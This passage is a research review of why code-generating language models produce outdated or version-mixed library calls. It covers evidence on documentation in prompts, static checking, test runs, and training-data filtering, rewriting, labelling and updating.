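In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested different parts of the documentation separately. They looked for functions that library maintainers had added or changed since December 2023. In each task, the model had to fill in the missing part of a program. To pass, the program had to run and call the function the same way as a reference solution. For each model, the researchers kept only tasks that it failed three times without help and that a stronger model could solve with full documentation.

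The main test had 1,670 tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model.

| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

Without any of this information, the model chose the wrong function in 83.1% of the tasks. Giving it the name reduced this to 41.9%, but the model then passed wrong arguments to the function in 19.4% of the tasks. When the prompt listed the parameters too, this fell to 6.6%. Examples reduced both kinds of error further.

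The explanations may have done so little because they can't supply a name that the model has never learned.

Adding a function's name and parameters to the examples raised the share of tasks solved from 61.2% to 71.4% when the function had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% when it was new. An example contains a call that works, but it may not show which parameters have changed.

Models might also benefit from an explicit list of changes. *KCoEvo* (Kang, Lu et al., 2026) gave models a map of how functions had been moved or renamed between versions, then had them update old code. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 59.5% to 96.8% for updates between major releases, and from 16.7% to 53.8% for updates between minor ones. The study scored the updated code by comparing it with reference code, not by running it, and such a map comes close to containing the answer.

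In practice, a search tool has to find the right documentation. When Liu and colleagues supplied the five closest search results instead of only the right function's documentation, the share of tasks solved fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. Even when the search found the right function, the model did about six points worse than with that function's documentation alone. The other results may have distracted the model, or the search may have returned only part of the right entry.

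Liu and colleagues also trained the model further on tasks about some functions and tested it on others. With full documentation, it solved 83 to 85% of the test tasks, up from 71% before this training. Without documentation, it still solved at most 2.3%. The training therefore made the model better at using documentation but hardly reduced its need for it. The study doesn't count outdated calls separately, so it doesn't show how often the remaining errors mixed versions.

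### When the prompt overrides memory

Experiments with simple facts give some idea of when a model follows the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. On average, the models gave the memorised answer 58% of the time for a country's official language, but only 7% for a company's founder. Part of this difference arises because many of the smaller models had never learned the rarer facts.

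Larger models tended to rely more on memory. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was clearly more common for countries that texts mention often, although two of the largest, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. For some models, rephrasing the question could change how often they gave the memorised answer by 80 percentage points or more. When a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the single false sentence, every model followed the prompt more often, by a median of 19 points.

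If this carries over to code, an old call that appears in thousands of tutorials will be hard to override, and a full page of documentation should work better than a one-line note. Ashik and colleagues' results fit the second prediction. But the cases differ, because a model may have good reason to reject a claim about London and Poland, whereas a renamed parameter is plausible.

Documents in the prompt can also contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and products, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least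 72.5% of the original preferences. Coding assistants may face a similar conflict when a search returns one current manual and several old forum answers, or when a project already contains dozens of outdated function calls.

The documentation given to a model can itself be outdated. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program whose combat specification still referred to data fields that had moved to a new system. A coding agent followed the specification and routed the damage calculations through deprecated code. The agent's code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

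### Agents that can read the installed library

A coding agent can often read the installed files for the exact library version it has to use, but it doesn't always do so. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues recorded how agents used libraries whose source code and documentation were on the same machine. Given a short prompt to use the library and write little code, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of attempts, and in another 24% it only listed the files or checked the version.

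The agent failed to search the library only when the library was well known. This happened in 76% of attempts with pandas, a library for data tables, and 85% of those with Beautiful Soup, which extracts information from web pages. In 92% of these cases, the agent's program still imported the library. When agents did search a library, 64 to 87% of their search terms looked like the names of functions or other code elements, and few shared a word with the task. An agent that searches this way can confirm that a familiar function exists but can easily miss a newer one.

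With more detailed instructions to read the documentation, the agents almost never skipped it. Their programs became shorter and used more of the library's functions, but were no more likely to be correct. They passed 84.5% of the tests, compared with 85.9% with the short prompt. For well-known libraries, writing from memory may often be good enough, especially if the agent can run its code and fix it. Orlanski and colleagues didn't count outdated calls.

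Reading the documentation should matter more for features missing from the training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test with version 16 of Next.js, a framework for building websites.

| Access to documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Available if the agent chose to open it | 53% |
| Available, with an instruction to open it | 79% |
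| Index of the documentation always in the prompt | 100% |

In the second condition, the agent did not open the documentation in 56% of cases. Vercel, which develops Next.js, doesn't state which model it used or how many tasks there were. All the pass rates are consistent with a set of only 19 tasks, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

Next.js now includes its full documentation in the installed package, so the documentation always matches the installed version. New projects also include a file with instructions for agents to read the documentation before they write code. Next.js warns agents, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know", that its functions may differ from their training data.

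Agents also rely on memory when they choose which package version to install. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks that would normally require a package, without naming one. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Neither did so for Python or JavaScript packages, mostly because they used install commands that look up the latest release. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks on code, has no such command, so both agents wrote the version from memory and chose an outdated one every time.

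A tool that checked the registry and blocked outdated versions corrected 93% of these runs for Claude and 96% for DeepSeek. Sharma and colleagues measured only the version numbers, not whether the agents' calls were compatible with those versions. An older version can have security flaws, but it may also match the calls a model learned in training. Forcing the newest version without supplying its documentation could therefore break a program whose calls matched the older version.

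### What checking and running the code can catch

Developers can also look for errors after the model has written the code. Static checkers, which analyse a program without running it, can report that `client` has no attribute `ChatCompletion`, for example. If the checker has type information for the reply, it can catch a hybrid spread over two lines, such as a new call followed by `message["content"]`.

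*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested two such checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on Python code from six models, most of them old. The researchers also examined 200 failures from each of three test sets by hand. At least one checker identified the right problem in 4 to 38% of these failures, depending on the test set. The researchers estimate that better static tools could catch 48.5 to 77%.

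Some errors depend on data that a checker doesn't have. In pandas, for example, averaging one column can produce a different type of object than averaging several, and a later call may work on only one of those types. Checkers also rely on descriptions of each library's functions, and those descriptions are sometimes incomplete.

Finding an error doesn't ensure a good repair. Miranda-Pena and colleagues had another model use Pyright's reports to fix GPT-4's programs. On one test set, the share of programs that ran rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that gave the right answer rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

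Running the program catches errors that depend on the data, and in *GitChameleon 2.0* this feedback helped models more than documentation did. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) combined the two in a system that retrieves documentation, writes a program, and then checks and corrects it. On 300 tasks with fast-changing Python libraries, five models made 38.1 to 54.6% fewer library errors with this system than when prompted directly.

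An example from Majdoub and colleagues shows why the version used for the check matters. They asked GPT-5.2 for a program that uses LangChain, a library for building applications with language models. The program imported one component from `langchain.document_loaders`, an old location, and others from `langchain_openai`, a newer package. It fails with the current version of LangChain. Majdoub and colleagues don't show that it would fail with every version, and the old and new imports may have worked together during the transition. If they did, a test using a version from that period would not reveal the problem.

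A test run also catches only errors in the code it reaches. An outdated call in code that handles a rare failure, for example, may go unnoticed until that failure occurs. Neither method reliably detects an old call that still works. The superseded `client.chat.completions.create` passes both checks, and so does a deprecated function that maintainers haven't yet removed, unless the library issues a warning and someone reads it. If a function has kept its name and parameters but now behaves differently, the program may run and give a wrong result, which only a test of the result would catch.

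## Whether less but more consistent training data reduces the errors

Documentation, static checks and test runs can correct a model's answers without changing what it has learned, but developers could instead change the training data. If contradictory material causes hybrid answers, a smaller but more consistent dataset should reduce them. Several experiments have improved models by using less or tidier text, but most measured only benchmark scores, and none counted hybrid answers.

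"Clean data" can mean data treated in any of four ways. The table shows what each treatment would do to a well-written tutorial for version 0.28.1 of OpenAI's library.

| Treatment | What happens to the tutorial |
|---|---|
| Remove low-quality text | It stays, because it is clear and right for its version |
| Remove old versions | It disappears, along with everything in it that is still true |
| Rewrite text in one consistent form | It stays in tidier wording, possibly with the old call |
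| Label text by date, version or source | It stays unchanged, below a line that gives the version |

Only removing old versions and adding labels deal directly with contradictions between versions, so gains from filtering or rewriting could easily have other causes.

### Removing low-quality text

The best-known case for small, carefully chosen training data is phi-1, a coding model from Microsoft with 1.3 billion parameters. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with more than 35 billion tokens of Python code and Stack Overflow text. They asked GPT-4 to rate about 100,000 samples by their educational value for a student learning to code, trained a classifier on the ratings, and kept about 6 billion tokens. They added almost a billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5, and later 180 million tokens of exercises. phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval's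 short Python exercises, compared with 33.6% for StarCoder, a model twelve times as large trained on a trillion tokens.

Those two models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of filtering, but Gunasekar and colleagues also compared smaller models with 350 million parameters each. The score levelled off at 12.19% with unfiltered text, even after 96,000 training steps, but reached 17.68% after 36,000 steps with filtered text.

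Filtering gave a better result with less than half the training. But the filter selected files for educational value, not for consistent software versions. The paper's example of a file with high educational value calls `torch.norm`, which PyTorch's maintainers had already deprecated. HumanEval also doesn't test the use of outside libraries, so a higher score is little evidence of whether a model blends incompatible approaches.

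Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that phi-1 knew less than larger models about specific APIs and less common packages. Before its training on exercises, the model made up calls when asked for a program with Tkinter, Python's toolkit for windows and buttons. Afterwards it used the right ones, although the exercises didn't include Tkinter. The exercises seem to have helped the model use what it had already learned. But it still invented functions. In a conversation that the paper presents as an improvement, phi-1 recommends `matplotlib.pyplot.rotate`, a function that doesn't exist.

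The follow-up, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), has evidence for and against using less data. A model trained on a filtered 15% of a web dataset outperformed a model of similar size trained on all of it on benchmarks. But more uniform data gave worse results on code. A model trained on synthetic textbooks without this web text solved 34.1% of HumanEval, while one trained on both solved 41.4%.

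The harm done by low-quality text depends on what it contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge they stored per parameter. In one experiment, an eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, each shown to the model 100 times. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, who rarely appeared more than once. This junk reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm.

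Old tutorials are probably closer to the repetitive junk, because many of them contain the same few calls. If so, they shouldn't take up much of a model's capacity. But the junk biographies were about different people from the useful ones and didn't contradict them, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on an old call hurts a model's ability to learn the new call for the same task.

Random noise doesn't contradict anything either, and its effect depends partly on the model. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the training sequences with random tokens. Before this noisy training, they gave some models a short warm-up on artificial sequences with a learnable structure. With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model given a 65-million-token warm-up needed 49% less ordinary text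 to reach the same loss as a model without one. So developers can reduce the harm from noise without cleaning the data. Unlike random tokens, though, an outdated tutorial is easy for a model to learn from, which is why it can mislead.

Guo and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that automated filters can also mistake useful rare documents for low-quality text. One such document might be a software library's terse changelog that records a renamed parameter. If a filter deletes it and leaves only one other mention of the new name, the model may have to guess that name, much as it does with other facts it has seen only once, even in error-free data.

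### Rewriting text in one consistent form

Rewriting training data keeps most of the content but changes how it is expressed. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) tested this with Python code in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on about 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were code. They changed only the code between runs, keeping the model, the other text and the number of tokens the same.

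They started with files from The Stack v2 and removed those with syntax errors or a low score from a program that checks coding style. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then rewrote the remaining files twice.

| Change to the code | Gain on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Filter out files with syntax errors or poor style | 1 to 2 points |
| Rewrite the rest to follow one style guide | 7 to 9 points more |
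| Rewrite again as efficient, self-contained programs | 5 to 6 points more |

With the same number of tokens, a model trained on the final dataset also scored 17.0 points higher than one trained on Stack-Edu, a collection filtered for educational value. When Fujii and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2-7B and 20 billion tokens, the difference was 10.3 points.

The first rewrite is the most direct test of consistency here, because it gave the files uniform naming, type annotations and structure. But it also added explanations and error handling, and the larger model may have improved the files in other ways. Fujii and colleagues also used the larger model to score each file on ten criteria from the same style guide, and discarded files that scored below 6 out of 10. This filter raised the results by less than one point over the ordinary style check, so selecting files that already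 followed the guide helped much less than rewriting files to follow it. The selected files may still have been too varied, or most of the gain from rewriting may have come from what the larger model added. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same model rewrite the files equally well but in many different styles.

A consistent style didn't stop models from inventing names. Fujii and colleagues found that models trained on the first rewrite still tried to import libraries that don't exist or call undefined functions, but they don't say how often. They designed the second rewrite to fix this by making every program self-contained, for instance by writing out code that the original had imported. They don't report whether this made invented imports rarer. If it did, the models may have learned to use fewer libraries rather than to use them correctly.

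The first rewrite also lowered scores by about 10 points on MBPP, another set of Python exercises. The rewriting had standardised function names, and the trained models did the same in their answers. The tests called the functions by their original names, so the programs failed even when their logic was right. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP for this reason. A similar problem could arise if developers rewrote all their training code for the newest version of a library. The model would be more consistent, but less useful to anyone whose project needs an older version.

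Rewriting could even create files that mix incompatible library versions, because the model that rewrites them has its own knowledge cutoff and might update one outdated call in a file but leave another. Fujii and colleagues' style rules didn't cover library versions, and the researchers didn't check whether the rewritten calls were still compatible with each other.

### Replacing the web with generated text

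*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by training models entirely on generated text. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens, mainly questions, reasoning and answers that language models wrote from passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Because each factual answer is based on a passage, the training text should contain fewer false statements than the web.

The fairest comparison used three 600-million-parameter models with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. One was trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDF documents. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, even after the other two had received extra training in answering questions.

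Greater factual consistency is unlikely to explain most of that lead. Wikipedia is already much more consistent than the web, and SYNTH's facts come from it, yet the model trained on Wikipedia did about as badly as the one trained on PDFs. The question-and-answer format and the choice of articles probably mattered more. Both comparison models remained at chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which suggests they hadn't learned to handle such questions well.

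A separate test measured factual errors. The researchers asked models what they knew about 500 subjects, split the answers into single claims, and used another model to check each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision is

supported claims / (supported claims + contradicted claims)

Claims that the article neither supports nor contradicts don't count. The last three models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

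| Model | Training tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.6 billion parameters | 158 billion | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 65.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | about 5 trillion | 77.4% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion parameters | 50 billion | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion parameters | about 2 trillion | 82.9% |

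The small SYNTH model clearly outperformed Qwen3-0.6B, though it was trained on less than a hundredth as much text. Among the mixture-of-experts models, SYNTH's precision was slightly lower than both rivals', but the differences are within the margins of error. The paper's summary says SYNTH models have the highest precision at every size, which is wrong for this group. These models also differ in architecture, size and later training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the data.

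The choice of subjects also favoured SYNTH, because all 500 came from the articles behind its training text. On 600 other Wikipedia articles, the larger SYNTH model's precision fell to 62%, while OLMoE's was 81%. The SYNTH model declined to answer for 67% of these subjects, compared with 7% for OLMoE. A fifth of SYNTH's training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so the model was trained to admit ignorance. Such training could prevent many confident errors, but developers could add it without making the rest of the data more consistent.

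The results support the narrower claim that a small model can learn a chosen set of facts efficiently from well-designed text. The test counts outdated, mixed and invented claims together as contradicted. SYNTH also doesn't cover code generation yet.

### Removing old text

*TiC-LM* comes closer to testing the removal of old versions. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on Common Crawl one month at a time, from May 2013 to July 2024. In some runs, they used only the current month's text. In others, they also replayed text from older months, either as half of each month's training data or in a mix with equal amounts from every month so far. Each model was trained on 440 billion tokens in total, so replaying old text reduced the amount of new text.

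They then measured perplexity on the official documentation for 11 releases of PyTorch and 16 of NumPy. The table compares the runs with replay to the run without it, using the published averages. A negative number is an improvement.

| Change in perplexity | PyTorch, same date | PyTorch, earlier releases | NumPy, same date | NumPy, earlier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the text from older months | +3.5% | +4.1% | −3.1% | −2.5% |
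| Equal amounts from every month | +12.9% | +13.4% | −3.1% | −1.9% |

"Same date" refers to documentation from about the time of the newest training text. Old text helped with NumPy and hurt with PyTorch. The researchers attribute this to NumPy being an old library that features most prominently in the earlier crawls. PyTorch came out in 2016, so replaying text from 2013 to 2015 leaves less training time for text that could mention it.

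The results for earlier releases also suggest that the old crawls diluted the relevant text rather than contradicting it. If old text had hurt mainly by describing outdated versions of PyTorch, it should have helped the model predict the documentation for those versions. Instead, it made those predictions worse by about the same amount.

The pattern was similar on question-and-answer sites. Training on less old text improved predictions of Stack Overflow answers, while more old text helped with mathematics, which changes slowly. No single cut-off date would suit every subject a general-purpose model covers.

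This isn't a full test of removal, because every run began with 110 billion tokens from May 2013. Lower perplexity also doesn't mean a model writes calls that fit together.

Fujii and colleagues' first filter discarded every file that Python 3.10 could not compile, which was 9.7% of the total. It must have removed a good deal of Python 2 code along with the broken files, because Python 2, the previous generation of the language, allowed statements such as `print "hello"` that Python 3 rejects. Yet this filter and the style check together raised HumanEval scores by only 1 to 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B had already finished its original training, which probably included Python 2, so the filter could only limit further exposure to it.

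Deleting old material would also make a model less useful to projects that still require old versions, and Cipollone and colleagues found many of these. It might not prevent hybrids either. A model that had learned only version 1 of OpenAI's library could still add a new-style call when a programmer asked it to add a function to a program written for version 0.28.1.

### Keeping everything and labelling it

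Labelling old material keeps it in the training data and could help a model learn when it applies. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a simple label by putting the same special token, which had no prior meaning, at the start of every useful biography. With the token, junk data reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of only 2, instead of up to 20. When the model saw each useful biography 300 times, the token removed the loss entirely, whereas capacity without it was still three times lower. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can learn which sources contain useful knowledge without being told, and suggest putting domain names such as wikipedia.org at the start of web pages.

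Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this with ordinary web text. They trained two models with 1.6 billion parameters, each on 160 billion tokens from the same collection. For one model, they put the domain name before each document during the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. That model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for the model trained without domain names. A model trained without them needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. They trained each model only once, but adding domain names also helped at other model sizes and with two other web collections.

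The final stage without labels was important because a model that had seen labels throughout did much worse when they were missing from the prompt. On one set of science questions, it scored 28.8%, compared with 42.7% for the model that had never seen labels.

The labels also made the model easier to steer. Adding a suitable web address to each prompt, even an invented one, raised the labelled model's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. On a test of common sense, the labelled model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

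These results may help explain why stating a library version in the prompt made so little difference in LibEvoBench. If few training files begin with a version number, a model has little chance to learn what one implies. Adding version numbers to training files might make the same prompts more effective. But a domain name is a poor substitute for a version number, since answers about both versions of OpenAI's library can come from the same site. Gao and colleagues found that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and that meaningless codes worked in place of the addresses. Version labels would have to group documents by release instead of by website.

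Training with labels can also make a model perform worse when the labels are missing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained with and without labels on artificial text. The text came from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building sequences out of nested parts, so the researchers knew which hidden rules had produced each sequence. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring these rules from a short context. The equivalent in code would be a model that follows an explicit version number well but is worse at recognising the version from a single import line. Most programmers probably don't state a version, so this could matter a lot.

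*TiMoE* (2025) uses dates in another way, by training separate expert networks on text from different periods. When a question comes with a date, the system combines only the experts trained on text from that date or earlier. This prevents later knowledge from influencing an answer about the past, and the paper reports that the system accounts for time better than comparable models. The method doesn't fully solve the problem of old library versions, because the experts for earlier periods still contribute to answers about the present, and their training text includes pages that were already outdated at the time.

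### Adding new knowledge without erasing the old

Developers can also update a model after its original training, but this has proved difficult for code. *CodeSync* tests 14 models on changes to 220 functions and other API elements from six Python libraries, and provides 2,200 examples for further training. The models still had difficulty with the changes after this training, even with methods that teach a model to prefer one answer to another.

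One problem with updating a model is that new knowledge can replace the old. In experiments on facts with dates, methods that edited a model's weights were very successful at adding new facts, but afterwards the models answered only about 2% of questions about the old facts correctly. A later method that added both the old and new facts, each with the period it applied to, raised that share to between 20 and 30%.

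Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, obtained much better results by training on both the old fact and the new one. They used 8,819 pairs, each consisting of a fact and the one that replaced it, along with the period in which each was true. For every pair, they wrote four short statements that included these periods and paraphrased each statement ten times. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on these statements and on questions about them.

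In a second stage, they used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred answer was the correct one from their data, and the model itself had written the rejected one.

| Stage | New facts | Old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| Further training on dated facts | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Then ordinary preference training | 62.0% | 85.5% |
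| Or then their corrected version | 98.7% | 97.6% |

Ordinary preference training made the model worse because it taught the model to avoid correct facts. In 85.2% of the pairs, the rejected answer, which the model had written itself, had the correct fact and differed from the preferred answer only in style, such as length or wording.

Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore had another model identify the pairs that differed only in style, and reversed the preference in those pairs. They also gave the reversed pairs less weight, so that the two groups together would favour neither style. Out of 1,000 pairs, 148 would contain a real error and 852 would differ only in style. Each reversed pair would have a weight of 148/852, or about 0.17, so together they would count as much against the preferred style as the 148 ordinary pairs count for it. The remaining difference is mainly between right and wrong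 facts.

The result of the first stage matters more for the claim about blending. The model had trained on two incompatible answers for every subject and still gave the right one for the period in question almost nine times out of ten. A model trained on contradictory text can therefore still usually answer correctly, at least if the text includes dates and the questions indicate the period. The experiment has no comparison without dates, so it doesn't show how much the dates helped. Yamamoto and Kawahara also scored single facts, which gave the model little opportunity to combine an old answer with a new one.

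Libraries may be harder because one program can require many choices that all have to match. Yamamoto and Kawahara also wrote more training examples, about 40 paraphrased statements for each pair of facts, compared with an average of ten per API element in CodeSync's training set. More varied examples of both the old and the new call might improve CodeSync's results.

The order of the original training data may affect how easily a model can be updated. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) compares models trained on the same records, either in date order or shuffled. The 110-million-parameter model trained in date order seems to have taken about 53 steps to replace an old fact, compared with 89 for the shuffled one. Because both models were trained on the same text, its quality and quantity can't explain the difference.

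Although a model trained in date order updates faster, it could get less practice in using a date or version number to choose between answers. Nearby records come from the same period, so the year does little to help the model predict them, whereas in shuffled text the year helps determine which of several values is right. The paper's update speeds don't show whether the model gets less practice.

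Adding a date after training may not be enough either. *Set the Clock* (2024) is an early attempt to align an already trained model to a point in time. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the year a model gives when asked directly can differ from the year implied by its verb tenses. Further training easily changed the direct answer, but the implied year matched the new target in only one of eight models. The paper attributes this to the way pretraining builds a sense of time into ordinary language. By analogy, a model might learn to state that version 1 of a library is current and still write calls in the style of an older version.

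### Testing consistency at equal size

No published experiment seems to vary only the consistency of version information while keeping the amount of training data equal. The closest evidence is from Krestnikov's arithmetic models, which assigned much less probability to unseen wrong answers when their training text contained no errors. However, that comparison involved only random errors.

One difficulty in testing this is deciding what should replace the old material. Suppose a dataset has 7,000 programs for the old version of a library and 3,000 for the new one. Deleting the old programs makes the dataset smaller. Replacing them with new-version programs more than triples the number of new-version examples, so any improvement could come from the extra examples rather than from the consistency. Replacing them with unrelated code keeps the number of new-version programs the same, but the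 model loses what it would have learned from the old programs about the library in general.

Version tags would avoid this problem because they leave the programs and their proportions unchanged. The strictest comparison would use two datasets with the same files and tags, one with the correct tag on each file and the other with the tags shuffled. Researchers would have to shuffle the tags file by file, because a wrong tag used consistently for one version would still group that version's files together, as Gao and colleagues' meaningless codes did for websites.

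The test would also need programs with several version-dependent calls, some with a version number in the prompt and some without. Otherwise it could miss both hybrids spread over several lines and any harm the labels do when users don't state a version.
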